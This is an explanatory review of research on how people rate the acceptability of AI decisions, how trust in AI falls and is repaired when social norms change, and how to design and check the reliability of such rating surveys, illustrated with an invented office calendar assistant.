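# Human ratings of the acceptability of AI decisions, and trust repair after social norms change

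## What acceptability, social norms and trust mean in these studies

Acceptability ratings are scores people give to an artificial intelligence (AI) system's decisions for how well they fit the standards of a society or group. The system may be, for example, a chatbot, an office assistant or a robot. Researchers collect these ratings because an accurate system can still behave in ways that the people around it find inappropriate. Related research measures how much people trust a system, how trust drops after the system does something they object to, and what restores it.

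The two lines of research overlap when a group's standards change. A system that suited a group when its developers tested it may no longer suit that group some years later, even though nobody has altered it. Most experiments on trust in AI instead keep the standard fixed and have the system break it. Telling the two situations apart requires a few concepts from philosophy, social psychology and management research, and an example to apply them to.

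In an invented example, an office has a voice assistant that can read everyone's calendar. Somebody asks it where a colleague is, and it answers that the colleague is at a medical appointment until three. People in the office found answers like this acceptable and even handy at first, but two years later they find them intrusive.

### Social norms

A social norm is a shared standard in a group about which behaviour is appropriate in a situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as the rules that mark out what is "appropriate, allowed, required, or forbidden" for different members of a community. Most are informal, such as those about how close to stand to someone in conversation or how loudly to talk. Once a person adopts a norm, it guides their own behaviour and gives them a standard for judging behaviour. People who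 hear the office assistant can judge it by their norms even if it holds none itself. An acceptability rating records such a judgement on a stated scale.

Social norms depend on the situation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that revealing an employee's medical history to co-workers invades the employee's privacy, while revealing it to a medical team may not, even if the team are strangers. This reasoning comes from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its context. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) lists the five features the theory uses to describe a flow: the sender, the person the information is about, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is passed on. In the office example, the sender is the assistant, the subject is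 the absent colleague, the recipient is whoever asks, the information is a medical appointment, and the terms are that anyone who asks gets an answer.

According to *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024), deciding whether the flow is appropriate also requires identifying the relevant norms and checking that none explicitly forbids it and at least one allows it. The judgment can therefore change when the norms do, even if all five features stay the same. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply the theory to language models, notes that social norms constantly change and that such an analysis captures them only at one moment.

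The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), drawing on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, distinguishes empirical expectations (beliefs about what others will do) from normative expectations (beliefs about what others think one ought to do). A widespread habit is not necessarily a norm. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, for example, but they would do so whatever they expected of their neighbours. A norm can also exist when hardly anyone visibly follows it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik people hunted alone to avoid sharing their catch. They would have had no reason to hide if the norm of sharing had lapsed.

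Surveys can ask separately how common a behaviour is and how appropriate people think it is. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate everyday behaviours in particular situations, such as singing in a library, on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. They took the average rating in a society as its norm. Random subsets of participants also rated how common each behaviour was. In the invented office, a survey might find that everyone looks up everyone else's calendar, but that most people think it wrong to say aloud what is in there.

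### Personal approval and the perceived norm

Personal approval is what a rater thinks is right, while the perceived norm is what the rater believes most others in the group find appropriate. *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026), which models how beliefs about norms lead to behaviour, distinguishes both from what a person expects others to do. The three are linked but can differ.

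One common kind of mismatch is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people in a group privately hold a view and wrongly believe that the others do not. In a 1972 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A survey of working life is closer to the invented office. *COVID-19, normative attitudes and pluralistic ignorance in employer-employee relationships* compared the views of 4,609 employees on five workplace questions with their estimates of what the majority of employees thought. The widest gap was on disclosing where one goes on vacation. On a scale from 1 to 4, the employees' own answers averaged 2.74 and their estimates for the majority averaged 2.19.

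The gap matters because behaviour often follows the perceived norm. Warner and DeFleur reported in 1969 that discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society expected of them, rather than on what they personally thought right. Someone in the office who dislikes the assistant's answers may therefore keep quiet, assuming nobody else minds.

A norm shift is a change over time in what a group finds appropriate, whether or not any AI system also changes. Personal approval and the perceived norm can change separately. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes towards tattooed teachers, points out that a perceived norm can persist after private attitudes have changed, because public behaviour and institutions keep reinforcing it. An AI system can also reinforce a norm this way. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, warn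 that a robot upholding a norm most people privately dislike may give false evidence that the norm is popular.

Whether a norm has shifted at that stage depends on how "norm" is defined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brennan and three co-authors hold that a norm exists only if a significant proportion of the group has the corresponding attitude and a significant proportion knows this. On their account, if everyone in the office has privately come to dislike the announcements but nobody knows that the others have too, the old norm is already gone and no new one has replaced it.

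### Trust and its three grounds

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of a person or system whose conduct one cannot fully control. This definition is based on one that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* for people who work together. They distinguished trust from predictability. A boss who punishes everyone who brings bad news is predictable, but employees respond by withholding it. They also distinguished trust from cooperation, since people will cooperate with someone they distrust if a third party will punish cheating.

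In their model, trust depends on a person's general readiness to trust and on three perceptions of the other party. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good for the trusting person, apart from any profit in doing so. Integrity is following principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. For the office assistant, ability would mean getting the calendar right, benevolence would mean some regard for the people whose calendars it reads, and integrity would mean handling personal information by rules the office accepts. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust, so people may stop trusting an assistant that never gets an appointment wrong if they think it lacks benevolence or integrity.

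Mayer and colleagues define integrity as adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts. Someone who consistently pursues profit at all costs would have integrity under this definition only if the trusting person accepted that principle. Perceived integrity can therefore fall when the trusting person stops accepting a principle, even if the trusted party's behavior does not change.

This scheme is hard to apply to machines. Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to a party that the trusting person sees as acting with a will of its own, and it is not obvious what benevolence would mean for a calendar assistant. Researchers have applied the scheme to machines anyway. Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, applies all three grounds to robots, treating them as qualities people perceive in a robot, whether or not it has them. Others use a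 looser definition. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* describes trust as a belief or attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. The difference matters when comparing studies, because an employee may believe that the assistant is helpful and still be unwilling to put a private appointment in a calendar it can read.

### Violation, repair and recovery

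A trust violation is an event in which a system falls short of what someone expected of it, and their trust in it drops. This can happen without a malfunction. *When Robots Say No* (2025) lists both errors and unmet expectations as things that can compromise trust. A violation can damage trust on any of the three grounds, and the damage can spread. According to *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, a failure of competence in one area may worsen unrelated perceptions of integrity.

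Trust repair is a deliberate act meant to restore trust, such as an apology, an explanation, a promise or a change to the system. Trust recovery is the return of trust towards its earlier level, whatever the cause. Either can occur without the other. An AI assistant may apologise without restoring anyone's trust, or people may gradually start relying on it again after a few uneventful months without any attempt at repair. An experiment that finds higher trust after an apology shows recovery, but it also needs a comparison group that received no apology to show that the apology caused it.

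*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two functions of apology, either of which can repair a mismatch between behaviour and expectation. The regulatory function brings the offender's behaviour back into line with what the other person expects, and the informative function brings the other person's expectations into line with the behaviour. For the regulatory function, the office assistant could promise to say only that the colleague is away until three. For the informative function, it could explain that it reads out any entry the owner has not marked as private, so that people know what to expect and mark their entries accordingly.

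### Four cases

The norm in the office can stay the same or change, and so can the assistant, which gives four combinations.

| | The assistant stays the same | The assistant changes |
|---|---|---|
| The norm stays the same | It reads out the appointment, and the office still finds this acceptable. | After an update it also reads out the private notes attached to the appointment, which the office has never accepted. |
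| The norm changes | It reads out the appointment as it always did, and the office now finds this intrusive. | After an update it says only that the colleague is away until three, and the office now finds anything more intrusive. |

If neither changes, ratings and trust should stay the same. If ratings or trust still change, something else is the cause, perhaps a difference in who answered the survey.

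If the assistant's behavior changes but the norm does not, a loss of trust is easy to explain, because the assistant used to follow the norm and now breaks it. Experiments on trust repair typically resemble this case. Esterwood built a simulated warehouse in which a person and a robot process ten boxes together. The robot violates trust by presenting a box whose serial number does not match the one on the display. The matching rule does not change during the experiment. It is also more a rule of the task than a social norm, so a wrong box first casts doubt on the robot's skill.

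If the norm and the assistant both change, it is hard to tell which one affected trust. The update in the table follows the norm, but another might go further than the norm requires, so that the assistant refuses even to say whether the colleague is in. If trust rises after the update, researchers can credit the update only if they also know how much people would have trusted the old assistant under the new norm. One change may even have caused the other. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for the possibility that an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values by which people later evaluate it. An assistant that nobody has updated could also have this effect. Hearing appointments read aloud for two years might have weakened the office's objections, or created them.

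When only the norm changes, the assistant's answers from its first month and its last would look alike. It would still pass any test it passed at installation, provided the expected answers had not been updated. Yet people now see a violation, and by the definition above they are right, because the assistant falls short of what they expect. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the assistant is as predictable as before and adheres to the same principles, but the office no longer accepts those principles, so its perceived integrity falls. Some people may instead attribute the failure to a lack of ability (it cannot tell what is appropriate) or benevolence (it has no regard for the colleague).

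Coggins and Steinert discuss this case as one of outdated norms, in which a robot may begin to act inappropriately because its users have abandoned norms it still follows. Their example is the handshake, which many Europeans gave up within weeks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, give a similar example for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model trained mainly on text from before the pandemic could go on treating remote work as unprofessional after many industries had accepted it. Both arguments rest on plausible examples rather than measurements of trust.

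How often the case arises depends partly on how fast norms change. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a whole society's values take years, decades or even centuries to change, but who the relevant people are, or what they value, changes sooner. The handshake example suggests that norms can change much faster in an emergency. In a small group, ordinary turnover may be enough to change a norm. If half the office leaves and the newcomers have stricter views on privacy, the norm can change even if nobody changes their mind.

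People in the group may not recognise the shift in norms as it happens. Coggins and Steinert observe that an office worker who wore casual clothes twenty years ago would have seemed to be breaking the dress code, and that such people looked like pioneers only after later developments. Similarly, the first complaint from an employee about the assistant could be one person's preference or the start of a new norm. A system that updates its norms by watching its users can therefore do so too early or too late.

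To repair trust after picking a wrong box, the warehouse robot can promise to go back to picking the right ones. The office assistant can't repair trust this way, because people now object to its earlier conduct. An apology for a slip would be inaccurate, since the assistant did what its makers built it to do. Either the assistant has to adopt a new rule, or someone has to persuade the office to accept the old one again.

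## Asking people whether an AI decision is acceptable

To find out whether people in an office accept what their AI assistant does, a researcher has to choose raters, describe a decision to them, word a question and supply an answer scale. Each choice affects the result. In some experiments, people judge a machine more harshly than a human who does the same thing, but a different question about the same event removes the gap.

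### Whom to ask and what to show them

Since a norm belongs to a group, the raters should come from that group. A national sample can show what a country's residents think of office assistants in general, but not what one office finds appropriate. The researcher needs to survey both the people in the office who ask the assistant questions and those whose calendars it reads, because an answer that is useful to one person may embarrass another.

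Acceptability ratings also depend on who is asked. For *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (2025), Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues surveyed 197 people about ten possible AI systems. Five would do a job (lawyer, elementary school teacher, IT support specialist, telemarketer, and an interviewer who decides who qualifies for government support), and five would help with personal health, from suggesting healthier foods to giving medical advice. Men were more favourable than other participants to both developing and using the systems. Frequent users of generative AI were also more favourable, while people who knew more about AI ethics tended to be less favourable. A survey that mostly reaches an office's AI enthusiasts will therefore probably overstate how acceptable the office finds the assistant.

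Some raters answer carelessly or dishonestly. For *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (2021), Caro-Burnett and Kaneko asked people in several countries to rate what drivers did in unavoidable crashes. In three of the fifteen crashes, the driver hit three people to spare one or two others of the same age group. The researchers expected everyone to disagree with the driver's choice in these cases, but only about 65% of participants did. In pilot interviews, a few of those who gave unexpected answers had not understood the task, and more admitted to answering untruthfully because they feared being monitored. Employees might well have the same fear if their employer asked them to rate an AI assistant it had just bought.

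Researchers also have to choose whether to ask about a use of AI, such as using an office assistant that can read calendars, or a single decision, such as the assistant telling someone that a colleague is at a medical appointment. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked about uses in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. They had 589 US residents each rate 12 items from a list of 100, half from personal life and half from organisations, which gave about 70 ratings per item. Typical items were using AI to decide how much employees earn and letting AI make hiring decisions without human review. A list like this covers many uses, but a person can accept an AI system that sets pay and still reject a particular pay cut.

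Researchers usually present a decision in a vignette, a short description of an invented situation, and small changes to the vignette can greatly affect people's answers. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (O'Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025) reports seven vignette experiments. When the text described the robot in terms of mental states, participants held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. After the researchers removed the mental-state language and clarified the question about responsibility, participants instead gave the robot more credit for good consequences than blame for bad ones. Because the researchers made both changes, the mental-state language may not fully explain the reversal.

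Pictures can have a similar effect. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, people who read about a moral dilemma considered the same decision less ethical when a humanoid robot made it than when a human or a traditional-looking robot did. Raters in the office should therefore see or hear their actual assistant, a voice from a loudspeaker.

### Four questions

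Researchers mostly ask people one of four questions: whether they personally approve of the decision, what they think the norm is, whether the decision was wrong or permissible, or how they assign blame. The same person could answer these differently. For example, an office worker may think an AI assistant did something impermissible but still blame the manager who connected it to everyone's calendar.

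The survey of 100 items measured personal approval with the question "How acceptable or unacceptable do you find the AI-related action presented below?", on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average ratings ranged from 1.31, for allowing an AI system to make decisions about launching nuclear bombs, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy. Twenty items, including the highest-rated one, describe things people do to an AI system, so the range does not describe AI decisions alone. Several workplace uses were rated below the neutral point of 4. Hiring without human review averaged 2.73, deciding pay and rewards 3.58, and evaluating performance and deciding promotions 3.64. Managing salary payments, which involves no judgement about what anyone deserves, averaged 4.22.

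Before giving these ratings, participants ticked whether each item is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability. A statistical model used the share of people ticking each quality to predict each item's average acceptability, after being fitted to the other 99 items. Its predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation between items, compared with 69.6% when it used only risk and benefit. Reduced accountability made a clear difference for organisational uses but not for personal ones.

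The 91.4% probably overstates how much the five qualities explain. The same people ticked the qualities and rated acceptability, so someone who disliked a use could have ticked everything bad about it. To check, Eriksson and colleagues separated the people who found a use acceptable from those who found it unacceptable, and gave the two groups equal weight when measuring its qualities. The qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation. This correction may also remove some real influence, since people may reject a use because they see more risk in it.

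Even personal approval has more than one meaning. Mun and colleagues asked participants both whether a system should be developed and whether they would use it. When the averages are converted into percentages, 63% wanted an AI telemarketer developed but only 46% would use its service. For IT support, 83% favoured development and 89% would use it. An employee might use the calendar assistant every day because everyone else does, while wishing that the company had never installed it.

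Questions about personal approval can also measure the perceived norm, even if the researcher doesn't intend it. In their crash study, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko told one group that the driver was human and another that it was an AI. The driver had already chosen whom to hit, and participants rated the choice from one to five stars. On average, they rated the AI's choices no lower than the human's. Each participant then rated a general statement about allowing experienced human drivers, or AI, to make ethical decisions, and ratings were lower for AI.

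To explain the discrepancy, the researchers used three versions of the general statement. The first asked for the participant's opinion, the second for their opinion setting aside society's views, and the third for society's opinion regardless of their own. Answers to the first two versions differed, so the researchers concluded that people asked simply for their opinion had been giving weight to what they thought society wanted. Hiroshima University's *Researchers study society's readiness for AI ethical decision making* attributes the rejection of AI mostly to such beliefs about society.

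The experiment found a gap between AI and human drivers when people answered a general question, but not when they rated particular decisions. One possible explanation is that beliefs about society caused the gap, and it disappeared because people gave their own view and society's separately. The two tasks may also concern different things, because a person can agree with every choice a machine makes and still object to letting machines make such choices.

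Questions about wrongness, permissibility and blame come from moral psychology. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, describe a progression from simple to complex judgements. People first evaluate something as good or bad, and can then judge whether a norm permits or forbids it and whether an intentional act was wrong. Blame is the most complex judgement, because it also depends on how far the agent caused the harm, what it intended and whether it could have prevented the outcome. Of the four questions, blame is the furthest from acceptability, because it concerns who should answer for a decision at least as much as the decision itself.

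Their first experiment shows that the result can depend on which question people are asked. They gave 195 students a version of the trolley dilemma, in which an agent can let a runaway trolley kill five people or divert it so that it kills one. The agent was either a railway worker or an AI program, and students judged its behaviour on 100-point sliders. They blamed the AI more than the human (44 against 32) and rated its behaviour as less moral (53 against 62). Ratings of permissibility and wrongness did not differ significantly, so a researcher who had asked only about wrongness would have missed the difference in blame.

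Low blame for a machine is also poor evidence that people accept what it did. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) had 513 people read about an employee, a company or a robot using a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. They rated the action about equally wrong in all three cases, but generally blamed the robot somewhat less. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when the pollution made others ill than when rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible, though the study did not test this.

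### Paying raters to report the norm

A researcher who wants the perceived norm can simply ask raters what most others think. The drawback is that raters have no particular reason to think hard about other people, and may just repeat their own opinion. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published a method in 2013 that gives them a reason. It works as follows:

1. The researcher describes a situation and lists the actions open to the decision-maker.
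2. Each rater marks every action on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate".
3. The researcher picks one action at random and finds the most common answer to it among the raters.
4. Everyone who gave that answer receives a bonus.
5. The researcher converts the four answers into −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and averages them for each action.

A rater who privately thinks an action is perfectly fine, but expects most others to mark it as inappropriate, has a better chance of a bonus if they mark it as inappropriate too. All the raters are trying to match one another, and a norm they all know about gives them an answer that each can expect the rest to choose. The method therefore measures the perceived norm, even where people are all mistaken about each other's private views. It can go wrong if some other answer stands out for a reason unrelated to the norm,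 since raters could then agree on that answer instead.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used this method to compare people with language models. Their first experiment is based on the dictator game, in which one player receives £10 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. A representative sample of 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated all 11 possible splits in whole pounds. About half read that a person was deciding, and the rest read that a person had delegated the task to a large language model. Everyone received £0.75, plus £0.50 if they matched the most common answer in their own half.

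In both halves the equal split had the highest average rating, so people saw the same choice as best whether a person or the model made it. The model was rated lower than a person for the eight of 11 splits that gave away between £0 and £7. These differences were statistically significant and ranged from 0.10 to 0.21. Neighbouring answers on the scale are two-thirds of a point apart, so the largest difference is about a third of a step. The equal split averaged roughly 0.78 for a person and 0.58 for the model. For gifts of £8 or more there was no reliable difference.

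One figure in the paper's table of differences appears to be a misprint. For a gift of £0, the table gives a mean difference of −0.010, which lies outside its own 95% confidence interval of −0.152 to −0.049. The intended value is almost certainly −0.100, because the interval's midpoint is −0.10 and the gap is also 0.10 in the paper's regression results. The misprint doesn't change the conclusion for that split.

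A more serious problem is that the instructions make it unclear what the ratings mean. They defined socially appropriate behaviour as what most people agree is correct or ethical, and offered a bonus for matching others, but raters were also told to answer truthfully based on their own opinions. Some may have reported personal approval instead of the norm. In addition, the version about the language model describes the model as receiving and keeping the money, although it was acting for a person. Raters may have disliked the selfish splits because a machine has no obvious use for £10. Nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over the whole £10 when the model was deciding, which fits this explanation. The drop for the equal split suggests that some raters may also have objected to the delegation itself.

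In the second experiment, 1,505 US residents rated a game in which the second player can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. They considered rejection about equally appropriate whether a person or a language model acting on a person's behalf did it. They found it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half the money when the model made it than when a person did. For offers of half or less, there was no reliable difference. Niszczota and Antoniou interpret this as a norm that a model should not be too generous with the money of the person it works for. An assistant's role may therefore matter as much as its being a machine, and in the office people may expect it to protect the absent colleague more than to help whoever is asking.

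### Scales and comparisons

The researchers above used yes-or-no answers, four-point scales, star ratings, seven-point scales and sliders. Only some of these let a rater stay neutral. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, a research team's account of its own experiments, describes participants judging an employee who refuses to help a co-worker with a reputation for selfishness. Most rated the refusal as neither good nor bad. Krupka and Weber's four-point scale has no midpoint, so these participants would have had to choose one side or the other.

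However, an average near the middle of a scale can come from people who disagree strongly rather than people who are neutral. In the survey of ten systems, the average for developing an AI lawyer was 0.04 on a scale where yes counts as 1 and no as −1. That means 52% were in favour and 48% against, and most people were fairly confident of their answer. If an office is split like this over its assistant, the researcher should report how many people chose each answer, because the average alone would hide the conflict.

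A scale can also combine agreement and confidence in a single rating. In the crash study, one star meant total disagreement with the driver, while two stars meant the participant was inclined to disagree but thought the pictures might be missing relevant information. A participant who disagreed mildly but was quite sure had no suitable answer. Mun and colleagues avoided this by asking for a judgement first, then asking separately for confidence in it on a scale from 1 to 5.

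Finally, each rater can see one decision-maker or several. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* used both designs. In the first study, each participant saw one manager's verdict on the employee who refused to help. The manager was either human or AI, and acceptance of the verdict did not differ significantly between the two. In the second study, participants saw a human manager and an AI manager who disagreed. They preferred the AI's verdict when the AI called the refusal good and the human called it bad, but had no preference when the verdicts were swapped.

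Showing raters both the assistant and a human receptionist gives them a common standard of comparison, but it also lets them guess what the researcher is interested in. Showing each rater only one avoids the guessing, but it takes more people to detect a small difference. Showing both suits an office that is choosing between the two, because its staff will make the comparison anyway. If the assistant is already in place and nobody is proposing an alternative, ratings of the assistant alone are closer to everyday experience.

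### Whether people hold machines to different norms

People can judge machines differently from humans in two ways. They may rate a machine lower than a human whatever it chooses, which suggests that they do not want a machine making the decision. Or they may apply a different norm to the machine, expecting it to choose differently from a human. Researchers can distinguish these only by varying both the agent and its choice.

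The best-known evidence that people apply different norms to robots and humans comes from dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) compared judgements of humans and robots in two online experiments with 316 people. Participants considered the sacrifice more permissible for a robot than for a human, and fewer thought it wrong for a robot. They blamed a human much more for acting than for holding back, but blamed a robot almost as much for holding back as for acting. In three later studies, reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found that people blamed robots more for doing nothing and humans more for acting. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, reports similar patterns of blame for robots in the United States and Japan.

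Other researchers have found that people disapprove of AI decisions in general, whichever option the AI chooses. In the trolley experiment by Zhang and colleagues, students blamed the AI more than the human both when it diverted the trolley and when it did nothing, so there was no sign that they expected it to choose differently from a human. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found across nine studies that people mostly did not want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because machines lack a complete mind. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko point out that those studies used questions like their own general statements, on which AI drivers did worse. The dictator-game ratings fall in between. Raters marked the language model down for most splits, especially the selfish ones, but agreed on which split was best.

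Several experiments found no difference between judgments of humans and machines. Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment with the footbridge dilemma, in which saving five people means pushing someone to their death. Students judged pushing much more harshly than doing nothing, but whether the agent was a human or an AI made no significant difference on any of the four questions. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, and to the same extent for humans and machines.

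Some of these null results may reflect small samples. Niszczota and Antoniou calculated that they needed about 550 people in each group to detect a small difference reliably across 11 tests. The footbridge experiment had fewer than 100 for each type of agent, so it could have missed a gap as small as the one in the dictator game. Small samples also make positive results less stable. When Zhang and colleagues gave both dilemmas to 236 new students, the overall differences in morality and blame between human and AI did not reappear. The new students did rate the AI's behaviour in the trolley dilemma as less permissible, which the earlier participants had not done.

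Differences between how people judge machines and humans are clearest when people say whether machines should make a type of decision at all. The differences vary much more when people judge a particular act, so the evidence does not support a general rule that people judge machines more harshly than humans, or that they judge both by the same norms. Most of this research concerns life and death, and in a trolley dilemma every option is terrible. An office assistant can usually avoid giving offence by saying less, so the dictator game may be a better guide to that case, since it too includes an option that nearly everyone can accept.

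### Questions for the office assistant

An office survey could begin with this vignette: "Sam asks the assistant where Maria is. It answers that she is at a medical appointment until three. Maria had not marked the calendar entry as private." The table contrasts weak follow-up questions with better ones.

| Weak question | Problem | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Do you like having the assistant? | It covers everything the assistant does, and someone can like the assistant but not this answer. | How acceptable or unacceptable do you find the assistant's answer to Sam? (1 to 7) |
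| Should the assistant violate Maria's privacy? | The word "violate" already contains the verdict. | Use the neutral question above and let raters reach their own verdict. |
| Do people think this is acceptable? | "People" could mean the rater, the office or the whole country. | Which answer to the first question do you think most people in this office chose? (with a small bonus for being right) |
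| Was the assistant wrong? | "Wrong" could mean that Maria was somewhere else. | Going by the written and unwritten rules of this office, may the assistant give this answer? |
| Is the assistant to blame? | Raters who blame a person have nowhere to say so. | How much blame, if any, does each of these deserve: the assistant, its maker, the manager who set it up, Sam, Maria? |
| Would you rather have a human receptionist? | It mixes the answer with who gives it. | Show half the raters the same vignette with a receptionist in place of the assistant, and compare the ratings. |

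The question about blame lists several candidates because blame can shift between them. In the third study by Meier and colleagues, more blame for one agent meant less for the other, whether it was human or machine. The survey should also be anonymous, and ideally run by someone other than the employer, so that employees have less reason to give the answer they think management wants.

The researcher can also borrow the list of actions from Krupka and Weber. Instead of rating one answer, people would rate each way the assistant could have responded to Sam: saying nothing, that Maria is away, that she is away until three, that she is at an appointment until three, that the appointment is medical, or the name of the clinic. If the ratings stay high until the word "medical" and then drop, people in the office object to that detail but not to the assistant saying where people are. If the ratings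 are low from the start, a more discreet answer will not be enough.

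## Checking whether the ratings are reliable

Suppose 40 people in a large office rate the assistant's answer about Maria on the scale from 1 to 7, and their average is 3.4. Before relying on this average, a researcher has to ask whether the raters agree with each other, whether another 40 people from the office would give a similar average, and whether each person would give the same rating next week. The researcher needs a separate statistic for each question, because raters may disagree widely while their average hardly changes from one sample to the next, and someone who disagrees with all their colleagues may do so consistently for years.

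### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can mislead, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer, then:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, had three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas and choose between two options. In one dilemma, a teacher must decide whether to report a friend who bullies students. Two of the annotators agreed with each other on 65 of the 100 decisions. They would have agreed on about 50 by chance, so kappa was (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30.

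Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. For each case, the researcher calculates the share of rater pairs that agree. With three raters, a two-to-one split means one pair in three agrees. Po is the average of these shares across all cases. To get Pe, the researcher squares each answer's overall share and adds the squares. If 60% of all answers are "acceptable" and 40% are "unacceptable", Pe is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

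In their basic form, both kappas count any two different answers as complete disagreement. That wastes information on a seven-point scale, where 6 is much closer to 7 than 1 is. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible still:

α = 1 − Do / De

Here Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected from randomly shuffling the ratings among the cases. The researcher decides how to measure disagreement, for example as the squared difference between two scores. Alpha also works when each rater saw only some of the cases, as in most large surveys.

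For numerical ratings, a common alternative is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all the variance in the ratings that lies between the cases. The form known as ICC(2,1) describes a single rater from a larger pool:

ICC(2,1) = Vcases / (Vcases + Vraters + Vrest)

Vcases is the variance between cases, and Vraters is the variance from some people rating everything more harshly than others. Vrest is the remaining variance, which includes sincere opinions about particular cases as well as careless answers.

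Cronbach's alpha measures whether a person's answers to different questions go together, not whether raters agree with each other. *Are Utilitarian/Deontological Preferences Unidimensional?* reports an alpha of 0.92 for 12 dilemmas in which people rated how acceptable it was to harm one person to save others. People who accepted the harm in one dilemma therefore tended to accept it in the rest. Alpha could be this high even if half the group accepted the harm every time and the other half never did.

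### What raters agree about

Agreement depends heavily on the question. The three annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32 when they chose what to do from the dilemma alone, and 0.36 after they had also read the negative consequences of each option. Their kappa was 0.92 when they judged which option was better for the person described, leaving aside what was right overall. The two questions can have different answers, as in the bullying case, where silence is better for the friend but the majority chose to report. The same people were reading the same texts, so careless reading is unlikely to explain why they agreed so little on the decisions.

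Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025), in *That is Unacceptable*, found a similar contrast with 57 students, activists and researchers, who read YouTube comments about controversies involving six celebrities. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 for whether a comment attacked the celebrity, defended them or was neutral, but only 0.22 for how unacceptable the comment was on a four-point scale. Participants rated people's comments rather than AI decisions, but the question is close to the one in the office survey. Agreement was also low in *MoralCLIP* (2025), where people assigned moral labels to images, with alpha ranging from 0.18 for fairness to 0.42 for care.

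Verbal labels for agreement scores are imprecise. Shafiei and colleagues call scores of 0.32 to 0.36 moderate, while Lo and colleagues call 0.22 fair and 0.50 moderate, so it is safer to compare the numbers.

Raters can agree much more closely when they apply a shared rubric. For *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), three co-authors rated 63 choices open to android characters in the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. They marked whether each choice protected or harmed humans, obeyed or disobeyed them, and preserved or endangered the android. Before they discussed their ratings, Fleiss' kappa was 0.94 for harm, 0.80 for obedience and 0.89 for self-preservation. However, they did not rate whether the choices were acceptable, and as co-authors they probably had more in common than strangers would.

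A rubric makes ratings more consistent by deciding in advance something that people outside the project might see differently. In the main disagreement about obedience, one author thought that an android defied its owner by escaping through a window, while another pointed out that the owner was attacking at the time and had not given an order. They settled this by counting only explicit commands and clear legal norms. In the office, a researcher could get excellent agreement by telling raters that any mention of health is unacceptable, but the ratings would then measure the researcher's rule instead of the office's norm.

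*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) warns that trying to maximise agreement between annotators can inflate it artificially and suppress natural variation in moral sentiment. The project's annotators therefore trained to be consistent without ignoring their own beliefs. Even so, the researchers chose their five main annotators partly for how well they agreed with others, which would raise agreement.

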